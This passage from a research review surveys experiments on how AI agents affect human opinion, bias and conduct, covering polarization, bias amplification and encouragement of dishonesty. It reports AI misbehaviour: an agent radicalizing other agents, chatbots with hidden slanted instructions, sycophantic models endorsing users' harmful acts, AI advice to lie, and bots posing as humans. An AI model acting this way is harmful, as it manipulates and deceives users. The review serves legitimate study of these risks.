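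When the agents ran on GPT-4 and debated in English, the weaker echo chamber ended with an average of 99 agents at "must not" and one at "better not to". The stronger one ended with 55 at "must not" and 45 at "must". Average extremity was about 2 in both, but the variance was almost zero in the weaker echo chamber and almost 4, the highest possible on this scale, in the stronger one. The simulation produced both outcomes from the example of the four people, depending on who talked to whom.

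The study also shows how easily such results change. With the older GPT-3.5 and the weaker echo chamber, all 100 agents settled on "better not to". On another topic, whether students with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate, GPT-4 agents split towards the two extremes in English but all became neutral in Japanese. People's opinions may also differ between countries, but a whole population is unlikely to become neutral after ten conversations.

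Other simulations also gave conflicting results. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites one in which networks of agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers gave them a confirmation bias, and another in which thousands of agents formed their own network and became polarized. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), agents took part in a version of the group polarization experiments done with humans. Their opinions shifted by an average of −0.09 scale points across 24 setups, so the basic effect found in humans was almost absent.

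Agents can also radicalize other agents. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) created 3,309 personas from the answers of real survey respondents. An "influencer" agent then spent 30 turns trying to make each persona's beliefs more extreme. It succeeded on every measure, including money pledged, dislike of opponents and acceptance of violence. The effect was stronger for beliefs that already mattered to the persona, and it spread to related beliefs.

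The influencer succeeded even with beliefs the personas considered unimportant, drawn from a list that included "Mountains are more inspiring than beaches". The personas became more willing to go to war after such conversations. People would presumably be harder to influence, and could stop replying. Both agents ran on the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may simply have followed the direction of the conversation. The experiment is better evidence of a security problem for AI agents than of how their users would react.

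### Why simulated polarization says little about users

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) ran the most careful test of these methods in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. They built 500 agents from an American election survey and put them on a simulated Twitter. A typical persona included the person's age, job and interests, statements such as "You are a strong Democrat", and a list of things the person loved or hated. They then removed some of the political statements and left everything else unchanged.

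When agents had full personas, those of different parties hardly ever followed each other. Removing the party, the past vote and the lists of loves and hates from the personas brought the share of links between parties closer to the 21.5 percent that another study found among American state legislators on Twitter. The agents still had political views, such as "slightly liberal". Most of the division had therefore come from a few sentences in the instructions.

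The agents were too partisan even before they interacted. Their thermometer gap was 15 points wider than that of the survey respondents they represented. Every Democratic agent described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats. Removing the loves and hates from the personas corrected the thermometer gap but not these judgments. No version of the personas matched all the human data.

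Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from turning survey answers into instructions. A survey records what someone thinks about an issue but not how often they think about it. A person may dislike a politician and still spend most of the day thinking about other things, whereas an agent reads the statement again each time it acts. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the personas did not make the agents focus less on politics.

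A model can also err in the other direction, as the title of *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) indicates. Simulations may help researchers choose which conditions to test, but they can't establish how people will respond.

The few experiments that put people into simulated networks mostly measure their impressions, such as how emotional a discussion seems. In *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), people rated polarized discussions as more emotional than moderate ones, by about 1.5 standard deviations.

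### Conversations that reduce division

AI can also reduce affective polarization, at least briefly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), American partisans talked with a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. People often avoid such conversations with humans. Participants would accept an average of 9.65 minutes of thinking about their own death to avoid talking for three minutes with a human from the other party, compared with 5.06 minutes to avoid the chatbot.

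In one of the five studies, 679 Democrats either spent ten minutes asking a "Republican" chatbot about environmental policy, debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders. Those who talked with the Republican chatbot later rated Republicans at 29.2 on the thermometer, compared with about 17 in the other two groups. In another study, 61 percent of people chose to talk with a real member of the other party rather than reflect on their own death, and a chat about immigration raised that share to 67 percent.

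Correcting false beliefs seems to explain part of the effect. Democrats had greatly underestimated Republicans' concern for the environment. The Republican chatbot also understated it, but by less, so talking to it made their estimates more accurate. A chatbot that exaggerated the differences between the parties more than its users did could presumably make matters worse. In a follow-up with 1,104 Democrats, there was a clear increase in warmth immediately after the chat but no reliable effect a week later, although pooling two of the studies suggests that a little remained.

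Kim and colleagues varied both the chatbot's party and its opinion. People whose chatbot agreed with them but came from the other party had a thermometer gap 5.3 points smaller than people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion. They also saw the parties as closer together on the issue. By the same comparison, a chatbot that shared people's party but disagreed with them reduced the gap by 3.1 points, mainly because people felt colder towards their own side. The experiment had no group without a political conversation, so these differences could partly be due to the agreeing chatbot from the same party making people more partisan.

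People's own positions did not change, which again shows that dislike and disagreement can change independently. Most of the effects had disappeared a month later. Participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so most people might not choose them unprompted.

Dialogue can have longer-lasting effects on factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The model answered the specific evidence each person had given, which it could not have done by choosing facts to please them.

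AI can also mediate between people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe a system that read the written opinions of a small group and drafted a statement that all its members might support. The members criticised the draft, and the system revised it. Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and their opinions moved closer together. The system did not pose as a member of the group, so it could not add to an apparent majority.

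Debates among several personas might combine some of these benefits by showing a user more than one side, but there is little evidence that they do. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes the effect of differing personas as understudied. Lee and Lee's experiment gives some reason for caution, since on questions of value, many participants who faced a divided group moved only towards a stronger form of their original opinion.

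## Amplification of bias

Bias, in the strict sense, is a systematic error of judgment. Someone who guesses strangers' ages badly is biased only if the guesses tend to err in the same direction. The word also covers prejudice, such as assuming that a woman is less suited to managing money. In AI research, political bias usually means a slant towards one party, whether or not there is a correct position to compare it with.

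Suppose people overestimate something by 3 points on average. A model that learns from their answers and also overestimates by 3 points has passed on their bias. If it overestimates by 15 points, it has strengthened the bias, and its users may end up further from the truth than the people it learned from. A group of agents can also create a bias through their interactions that none of them shows alone.

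In the main experiments on how people pick up a bias from AI, each participant used one AI system at a time, while the main studies of biases that form in groups of agents had no human users.

### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tracked a small bias as it passed from people into a model and then into other people. In the first stage, 50 participants saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53.1 percent of the time. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, so practice seems to have reduced it.

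The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, on these 5,000 answers. The network classified 65.3 percent of 300 new sets as "more sad", although again only half of them were. Its bias was about five times that of the people who gave the answers.

The network seems to have amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. People were right only 63 percent of the time, so the faces were often a poor guide to their answers. When the faces don't make the answer clear, a network trained to predict it does better by leaning towards the more common one. To check this, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct answers that they had altered just enough to add a 3-point bias, and its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers, 53 percent of them "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad". Nothing in the faces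 can predict a random answer, so the network does best by always giving the more common one.

In the last stage, 50 new people did the task alone and then did 300 more rounds with the network. In each of these later rounds, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Working alone, they chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. With the network, they chose it in 56.3 percent of their first answers, rising from 50.7 percent in the first block of rounds to 61.4 percent in the last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answers about the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

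Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network. Fifty participants studied the first group's answers and then called 54.8 percent of new sets "more sad", about the same as the first group. Another 50 saw these participants' answers and did not become reliably more biased. Two other groups of 50 received false information about whose answers they were seeing.

| Real source of the answers | Supposed source | Rise in "more sad" answers from baseline | Changed their answer when the source disagreed |
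|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 32.7% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11.3% |

People learned more bias from the network partly because its answers were more biased, but they also changed their answers two to three times as often when they believed the source was an AI. In many of the experiments on virtual characters, by contrast, a supposed human had more influence. The participants in this study may have expected software to be better than a person at averaging 12 faces, which would make it reasonable to learn from it.

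The researchers describe a snowball effect, but they ran only one cycle and did not train a second network on the answers of people who had used the first. Those people had no bias on average when they began using the network, because practice had already removed it. They then acquired a larger bias than that of the people whose answers had trained the network.

### Errors that remain when the AI has gone

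Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for portraits of a financial manager, 85 percent of the results showed white men. In the United States, only 44.3 percent of financial managers are men of any race.

Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. The six were a man and a woman from each of three groups: white, Asian and Black. They then saw the generated portraits, three at a time for a second and a half, and made the same kind of choice again with no AI images on the screen. Participants picked the white man 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the portraits and 38.2 percent afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the figure went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

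People can also pick up errors from an AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had participants classify images of tissue for an invented disease, some of them with advice from an AI that made systematic mistakes. When the advice stopped, those participants kept making the same mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* used a similar invented diagnosis in three experiments and found that a warning reduced how much of the AI's bias people adopted.

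This evidence doesn't show that such biases last. Glickman and Sharot took their final measurements shortly after people had seen the images, and they call for research on how long the effect persists. A bias that fades within an hour could still matter to someone who sees similar images every day, but showing that would require separate evidence.

### Biased chatbots and political choices

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether a biased chatbot could also sway people on politics. Political questions often have no right answer, and people tend to care more about them than about judging faces or tissue samples. The researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants knew they were talking with AI but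 not that it might be biased.

In one task, participants discussed two little-known topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor who had to divide money among four services. They proposed a division, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and gave a final answer. Most conversations were short, with about five messages from the participant. Participants changed their budgets most when the chatbot's politics were the opposite of their own. The table shows these changes in percentage points of the budget.

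| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Opinions on the little-known topics also moved towards the chatbot's side in most comparisons with the neutral version. In the exceptions, opinions probably had little room to move further. Republicans who discussed a conservative idea with the conservative chatbot did not become reliably more favourable to it, perhaps because they already liked it. On the liberal ideas, the neutral chatbot moved supporters of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal chatbot moved them no further.

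The chatbots in Fisher and colleagues' study pulled people towards the chatbot's side wherever they had started. This strengthens a slant in users who already share it and weakens it in users who don't, so it does not amplify bias in every case. Fisher and colleagues write that people shifted even more when the chatbot shared their politics, but their results do not support this, since the largest budget changes were among people whose politics the chatbot did not share.

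Recognising the bias did not seem to protect people from it. About 54 percent of the people with a biased chatbot recognised that it was biased, and Fisher and colleagues could not detect a difference between how far they moved and how far the others did. But people were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the researchers warn that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

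The way the chatbots argued may explain why noticing the bias did so little to reduce its influence. The biased and neutral versions used much the same persuasive techniques but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked about safety and veterans' sacrifices, while the liberal one talked about fairness and vulnerable residents. A user can recognise this emphasis as one-sided and still think veterans deserve more money.

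A stronger test of awareness is to warn randomly chosen people about the bias beforehand. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports such a test with 2,144 Americans, who each discussed an economic question with ChatGPT. The model's task was to talk them out of a view that most economists reject. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The warning gave them a reason to see the chatbot as an opponent, which most of Fisher and colleagues' participants can't have had.

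### Writing assistants with opinions

A writing assistant can influence people without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. Whenever the others paused, an assistant based on GPT-3 suggested continuations of their text. The researchers had set the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

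Independent judges then rated every sentence. People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Laziness explains only part of this effect, since participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted 11.5 percent unchanged from the assistant. The effect was larger among people who rushed, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

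The assistants seem to have changed the writers' opinions as well as their text. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the unaided writers. The differences were small, about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. Few participants noticed the slant. Ten percent of those who agreed with their assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

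Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because they feared that stating an opinion would make people stick to it. They also couldn't tell whether the assistant's facts or the act of writing had changed people's minds. Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in all, addressed both weaknesses. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes these experiments.

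The first experiment was about standardized tests. One group wrote with an assistant that favoured the tests, and another read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing unaided. On a five-point scale, the assistant group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who had no help. Reading the list had less effect. Even the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions shifted toward its side.

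In the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants who wrote with the assistant moved towards its side, while those who wrote unaided did not. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

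This conflicts with the results of the warning about ChatGPT. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT was openly arguing with people, who could argue back once they distrusted it, while someone writing an essay has no opponent to resist and the words on the page are partly their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it offers. A warning may make them judge suggestions more harshly, but it won't help them recall the ideas that the suggestions interrupted.

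Groups can influence people through the wish to fit in, but a single assistant's influence seems to depend little on that wish. The assistants studied had no names or personas, and participants' comments in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment gave little sign that they felt obliged to agree. It is therefore hard to say what effect using several assistants would have.

Ordinary assistants may also weaken opinions instead of pushing them to one side. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that took no side on the question. This change in what people wrote does not show that they had become neutral themselves.

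### Advice that reduces a bias

People can learn to be more accurate from an AI in the same way that they learn its errors. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They worked with three simple programs in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made large errors in both directions. People gave their own estimate before learning the program's.

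Participants' average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points with the biased program, while their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points with the correct one. In follow-up experiments in which people used only one program, both effects were larger and grew over time. Participants believed that the correct program had influenced them more than the biased one, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally. The program that made errors in both directions left participants no more biased than before, which suggests that people learned the bias because it was consistent.

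AI advice can also counter people's existing prejudices. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025), participants saw photographs of strangers and picked the character traits that fitted each face. Earlier research had measured how strongly people associate each trait with men or with women. Without advice, participants chose more "male" traits for men and more "female" traits for women, so the difference between their choices for men and for women measures their stereotyping.

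Participants then judged new faces while what appeared to be an AI system recommended two of the six available traits. The researchers had fixed these recommendations in advance. Participants stereotyped more when the recommendations followed the stereotypes. When the recommendations went against the stereotypes, the stereotyping disappeared and then reversed, with participants giving women more "male" traits than men. The reversed stereotype is still a bias, but the change shows that people's first impressions were easy to alter.

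In the second of four experiments, with 191 people, participants took on 46 percent of the bias in the stereotyped advice but only 29 percent of the bias in the advice that challenged stereotypes. They resisted the challenging advice mostly when it gave "female" traits to men, and accepted "male" traits for women more readily. In the later experiments, GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short written descriptions, which made the challenging advice more persuasive than bare recommendations had been.

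Participants could see the advice while they chose, so these experiments do not show whether either change would last once the advice was removed. Some people may simply have followed the recommendation.

### Biases that form among agents

A group of agents can develop a bias that a developer would not find by questioning each agent separately. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each encounter, two agents from a group of 24 independently pick a letter from a list, and both gain points if they pick the same one. An agent's instructions include the results of its last five encounters but do not mention a wider group.

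Every group eventually settled on one letter. With ten equally good letters, each should win about a tenth of the time, but some won much more often than others. In two of the four models, the agents' first choices showed no detectable preference, so an initial preference probably doesn't explain the uneven results in those models.

A simpler version with two letters, M and Q, shows how the imbalance forms. Neither letter has an advantage on the first and second choices. An agent that has just matched its partner nearly always keeps its letter, and one that has failed to match nearly always switches. On the third choice, an agent that has failed with M against Q, and then with Q against M, picks M 85 percent of the time. After the same two failures in the reverse order, it picks Q only 45 percent of the time. More of the later matches are therefore on M, each match makes M more common, and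 the whole group ends up using it.

Testing a model once, with no history, does not reveal this tendency. But it is still a property of the single model, which reacts differently to two histories that ought to be equivalent. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, relied on this to simulate very large groups, recording one model's response to every possible history and calculating what a population with those responses would do. Researchers could in principle find such biases by testing single models, if they covered the right histories and worked out how one leads to another.

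That study replaced the letters with pairs of words such as "his" and "her" and varied the size of the group. The group sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups based on different models could also settle on opposite words even when their single agents had almost the same preferences.

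Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a few lucky matches at the start can decide the outcome, but in a large one luck averages out and the slight imbalance in the agents' responses determines which word wins. Above a certain size, the same word won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so results from one group size may not hold at another.

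"Bias" here means a mismatch between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values, as Quadir explains in an account for City St George's, University of London. Neither word in a pair is a mistake, and a group that settles on "gay" has expressed no opinion of gay people. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. Critics have argued that the emergent behaviour in the original study cannot be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces what it saw in training. The researchers dispute this in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), but accept that more work is needed.

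*The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) studies something closer to prejudice in the ordinary sense, because it tracks stereotyped answers as agents discuss questions. It separately measures how often communication introduces a stereotype, how far the stereotype spreads and how much stronger it becomes. At worst, communication spread bias to more than 80 percent of the agents and amplified stereotypes more than threefold.

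Erica Coppolillo, Giuseppe Manco and Luca Maria Aiello put agents with the same view of a divisive topic into conversation. They expected an echo chamber, but the agents often drifted away from that view, usually in a liberal direction, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), Aiello's research group. Standard tests of the individual models did not detect this tendency. A user who sets up several agents to argue for a conservative position might therefore find that they abandon it.

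In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the pull of the current majority and the model's own leaning both affected which of two opinions agents chose. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's pull stayed the same or increased slightly, while the model's leaning tended to matter less. A large group may therefore be more likely to keep an opinion that its members would not have chosen separately. People rarely chat with 20 agents at once, but they may read posts from many more on a forum such as Moltbook.

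### Whether several agents would bias a user more than one

There is a simple statistical reason to think that several agents could bias a user more than one. Suppose a set of faces is evenly balanced between sad and happy, and each of five agents independently calls it "more sad" with probability 0.65. The probability that a majority of them says so is

10 × 0.65³ × 0.35² + 5 × 0.65⁴ × 0.35 + 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.76

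A majority vote cancels the agents' random errors but not their shared bias, so the panel is more biased than any of its members. If all five agents always gave the same answer, the figure would stay at 0.65. On sets where most faces are clearly happy, a majority vote would usually be more accurate than one agent. A panel can therefore make fewer mistakes overall than one agent and still expose its users to a more consistent bias, which they can learn.

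Groups of agents may not always amplify bias. If the agents have different biases, these may cancel out, and some of Lee and Lee's participants held more firmly to their own views when the agents sounded coordinated.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one biased agent or several, keeping the bias of each agent and the total amount of advice the same. They would also have to measure people's judgments before they used the agents and again afterwards, with no advice in view and preferably some days later. Comparing agents that answered separately with agents that first talked among themselves would show whether a bias that forms within the group reaches the user.

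Existing experiments each have some of these features. Song and colleagues varied the number of agents while keeping the arguments the same, but they measured opinions on questions without an agreed answer. Tsuchiya and Baba used questions with right answers, but their main results concern predictions people made while they could see the advice, so they show over-reliance rather than a lasting bias. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* examined the effect of meeting the same political slant on several simulated websites, including a feed in which one of 30 posts carried bad news about a candidate. However, its participants never faced a group whose members could agree with one another in front of them.

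## Encouragement of antisocial behaviour

People who could gain by cheating often hold back even when nobody would find out, because they want to think of themselves as honest. AI could make it easier for them to cheat and still see themselves that way. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) discusses 2021 work by the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis and colleagues, which describes the roles in which AI can influence ethical conduct.

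An AI agent can encourage antisocial behaviour as an adviser, a role model, a partner or a delegate. An adviser that recommends lying gives the user a kind of permission. A role model's example suggests that others behave the same way. A partner takes part in the misconduct and shares the blame. A delegate carries out the misconduct for the user, who profits while keeping a distance from the act and may not know exactly what the delegate did.

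Several AI agents acting as advisers or role models could make misconduct look normal, which is hard for one agent to do alone. When several agents act as partners or delegates, it could become less clear who is responsible. These are mostly inferences, because nearly all the experiments on AI and misconduct gave each person a single AI.

### Advice to lie

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people follow an AI that recommends lying. The 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the result. A reported one was worth £0.50 and a reported six £3, though only a tenth of participants, chosen at random, received this money. Nobody could check the rolls, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so the researchers could tell from a group's average how much it had lied, though not who had lied.

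Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying. People wrote some of these texts and could earn a bonus if a reader followed their advice. The others came from GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers had trained further on the human texts. Half the readers knew whether a person or the model had produced their text, and the rest knew only that the two were equally likely.

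| Advice | Source | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.98 |
| Be honest | Human, not disclosed | 3.92 |
| Be honest | AI, not disclosed | 4.00 |
| Lie | Human, not disclosed | 4.58 |
| Lie | AI, not disclosed | 4.59 |
| Lie | AI, disclosed | 4.61 |

People who received no advice lied a little, reporting numbers that averaged 0.48 above the 3.5 expected from honest reports. Advice to lie raised that excess to about 1.1, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. The AI's advice had as much effect as human-written advice, and readers who had to guess the source were right only half the time.

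Telling people that an AI had written the advice did not protect them either. This agrees with the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues on policy messages. However, the disclosure also explained that the AI had learned from advice written by other participants, so readers may have taken its text as a summary of what people like them thought. An earlier paper by the same team, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), reports the same pattern among 1,572 participants.

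Leib and colleagues also looked for signs that the advice made lying seem more acceptable. Participants rated several statements from 0 to 100. Among those who knew the source of the advice, people who had read advice to lie thought that over-reporting was more common (76 against 67 for readers of honest advice), more justifiable (41 against 28) and more appropriate (34 against 26). Participants gave these ratings after reporting their roll, so some may be excuses for having lied. They placed most of the responsibility on themselves and assigned about as much to an AI adviser as to a human one.

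If one short text can make lying seem more common, five agents that all treat lying as routine might have a stronger effect. Leib and colleagues did not test this, since each participant read one text. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants relied more on AI advisers when the advisers all agreed, but they were predicting incomes and second dates and had nothing to gain by being dishonest.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

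An adviser can also encourage bad conduct after the fact by telling people they have nothing to apologise for. The sycophancy that can make political opinions more extreme also affects how chatbots talk about a user's behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots are sycophantic about users' behaviour and how this affects people.

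The researchers first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Voters had sided against the writer in every post, but the models approved of the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases on average.

The models also endorsed harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, in 47 percent of the replies that took a clear side. The typical model took a clear side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set.

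Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

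| Experiment | Belief in being right, sycophantic minus non-sycophantic | Willingness to make amends, sycophantic minus non-sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a human or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for real quarrels, where people knew the other person and had already formed a view of what happened. According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. It is hard to say whether a chatbot would have more or less influence on a serious conflict.

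Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received non-sycophantic replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received sycophantic ones. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the researchers did not follow participants to see whether their relationships suffered. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason for the difference.

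People trusted a reply more when they were told it came from a human instead of an AI, but sycophancy affected their judgment about equally in both cases. Sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. They considered adding a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

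Each participant heard from one adviser. On the Reddit forum, a verdict carries weight because many readers agree on it. If several agents in a group chat all told a user "you did nothing wrong", their agreement would look like the same kind of verdict, even if one model wrote every message.

In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and that it either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The allegations concern conversations with a single chatbot.

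### Robots and avatars that urge people on

Friends can talk each other into risks that none of them would take alone. Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021), in *The Robot Made Me Do It*, tested whether a robot can do the same. They had 180 psychology students, most of them women, inflate 30 balloons on a computer screen. Each pump added a penny to the balloon's value. Students could cash in at any time, but they lost that balloon's money if it burst.

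A third of the students played alone. Another third played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, which gave the instructions and then stayed silent. With the remaining third, Pepper kept commenting, asking questions such as "Why did you stop pumping?", whenever a student cashed in before 50 pumps or burst a balloon.

The silent robot made little difference. Students whom the robot urged on pumped more, with a median 1.23 times that of students who played alone. They also burst 1.38 times as many balloons and earned about 1.2 times as much. The p-values for pumping are probably too small, because the statistical method assumes less variation between people than this task usually produces. But a separate test found that the difference in earnings was also significant (p = 0.02).

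They earned more because the robot's advice was good. A balloon was equally likely to burst at any of 128 pumps, so someone who planned to stop after n pumps could expect to win, in pence,

W = n × (128 − n) / 128

Average winnings are about 23 pence for 30 pumps and 30 pence for 50, with a maximum of 32 pence for 64. Students who cashed in before 50 pumps were being too cautious, and the robot told them so. The experiment shows that a robot can push people to take more risk, but the risk fell only on the students, who on average gained from taking it.

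Hanoch and colleagues also noticed that students who played alone pumped less after a balloon burst, while those with the talking robot did not. They suggest that the robot's encouragement outweighed the students' direct experience of the burst. But students with the silent robot did not reliably pump less either, so the encouragement may not be the reason.

A later experiment with the same game had a different result. In *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2023), 113 teenagers, aged about 17 on average, played both alone and with an on-screen avatar that looked like either a robot or a human. When the avatar urged them to take risks, they pumped 1,202 times on average, compared with 1,204 alone. When it urged caution, pumps fell from 1,158 to 1,042, and the average score fell by a quarter. The avatar's appearance made no difference.

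The teenagers were younger than the students, and their companion was a picture rather than a physical robot. Either difference might explain why only the robot increased risk-taking. Both experiments used one agent at a time. They provide little evidence about whether several agents would have a stronger effect, or whether people would take risks at someone else's expense.

### Bad examples in cooperation games

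AI agents can encourage antisocial behaviour by example, without giving advice. *How AI Will Rewire Us*, a 2019 article in The Atlantic by the sociologist Nicholas Christakis, describes an online game in which people could keep their money or give some of it to their neighbours, and the researchers doubled every gift. About two-thirds of players were generous at first. When the researchers added a few selfish bots that posed as human players, the people eventually stopped giving too.

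This is one of the few results in which several artificial players seem to have made people behave worse. The participants may only have been protecting themselves, since a player who gives and gets nothing back loses money. It isn't clear that the bots changed anyone's idea of right and wrong. The participants also took the bots for humans, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they know they are playing with bots.

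People who know that they are playing with computers often behave more selfishly from the start. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a review of more than 90 experiments that found this tendency. It also cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. This can happen even if the machines do not act selfishly themselves. People may just feel less obligation to a program, or less shame in front of one.

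*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* mentions research that simulates how AI players with different strategies affect cooperation, but the "humans" in those simulations are also programs.

Neyret and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a group of agents urging cruelty. Three virtual men urged participants to give electric shocks, but the experiment could not isolate the group's effect.

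### Partners and delegates

People who break rules together can justify it to themselves as helping each other, and can blame each other if it goes wrong. Someone who breaks rules with an AI partner might use the same excuses. For example, a person who invents an alibi in a group chat with four enthusiastic AI characters may feel that the whole group came up with it. There is little evidence for this effect, however, and the main experiments on dishonesty with AI study delegates, which act on a person's behalf, rather than partners.

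Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 participants ten die rolls each and paid them one cent per point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a simple program report them. There were three ways to instruct the program, which differed in how openly a participant had to ask for a lie.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
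|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | 95% |
| A program following rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, from fully honest to all sixes | about 50% |
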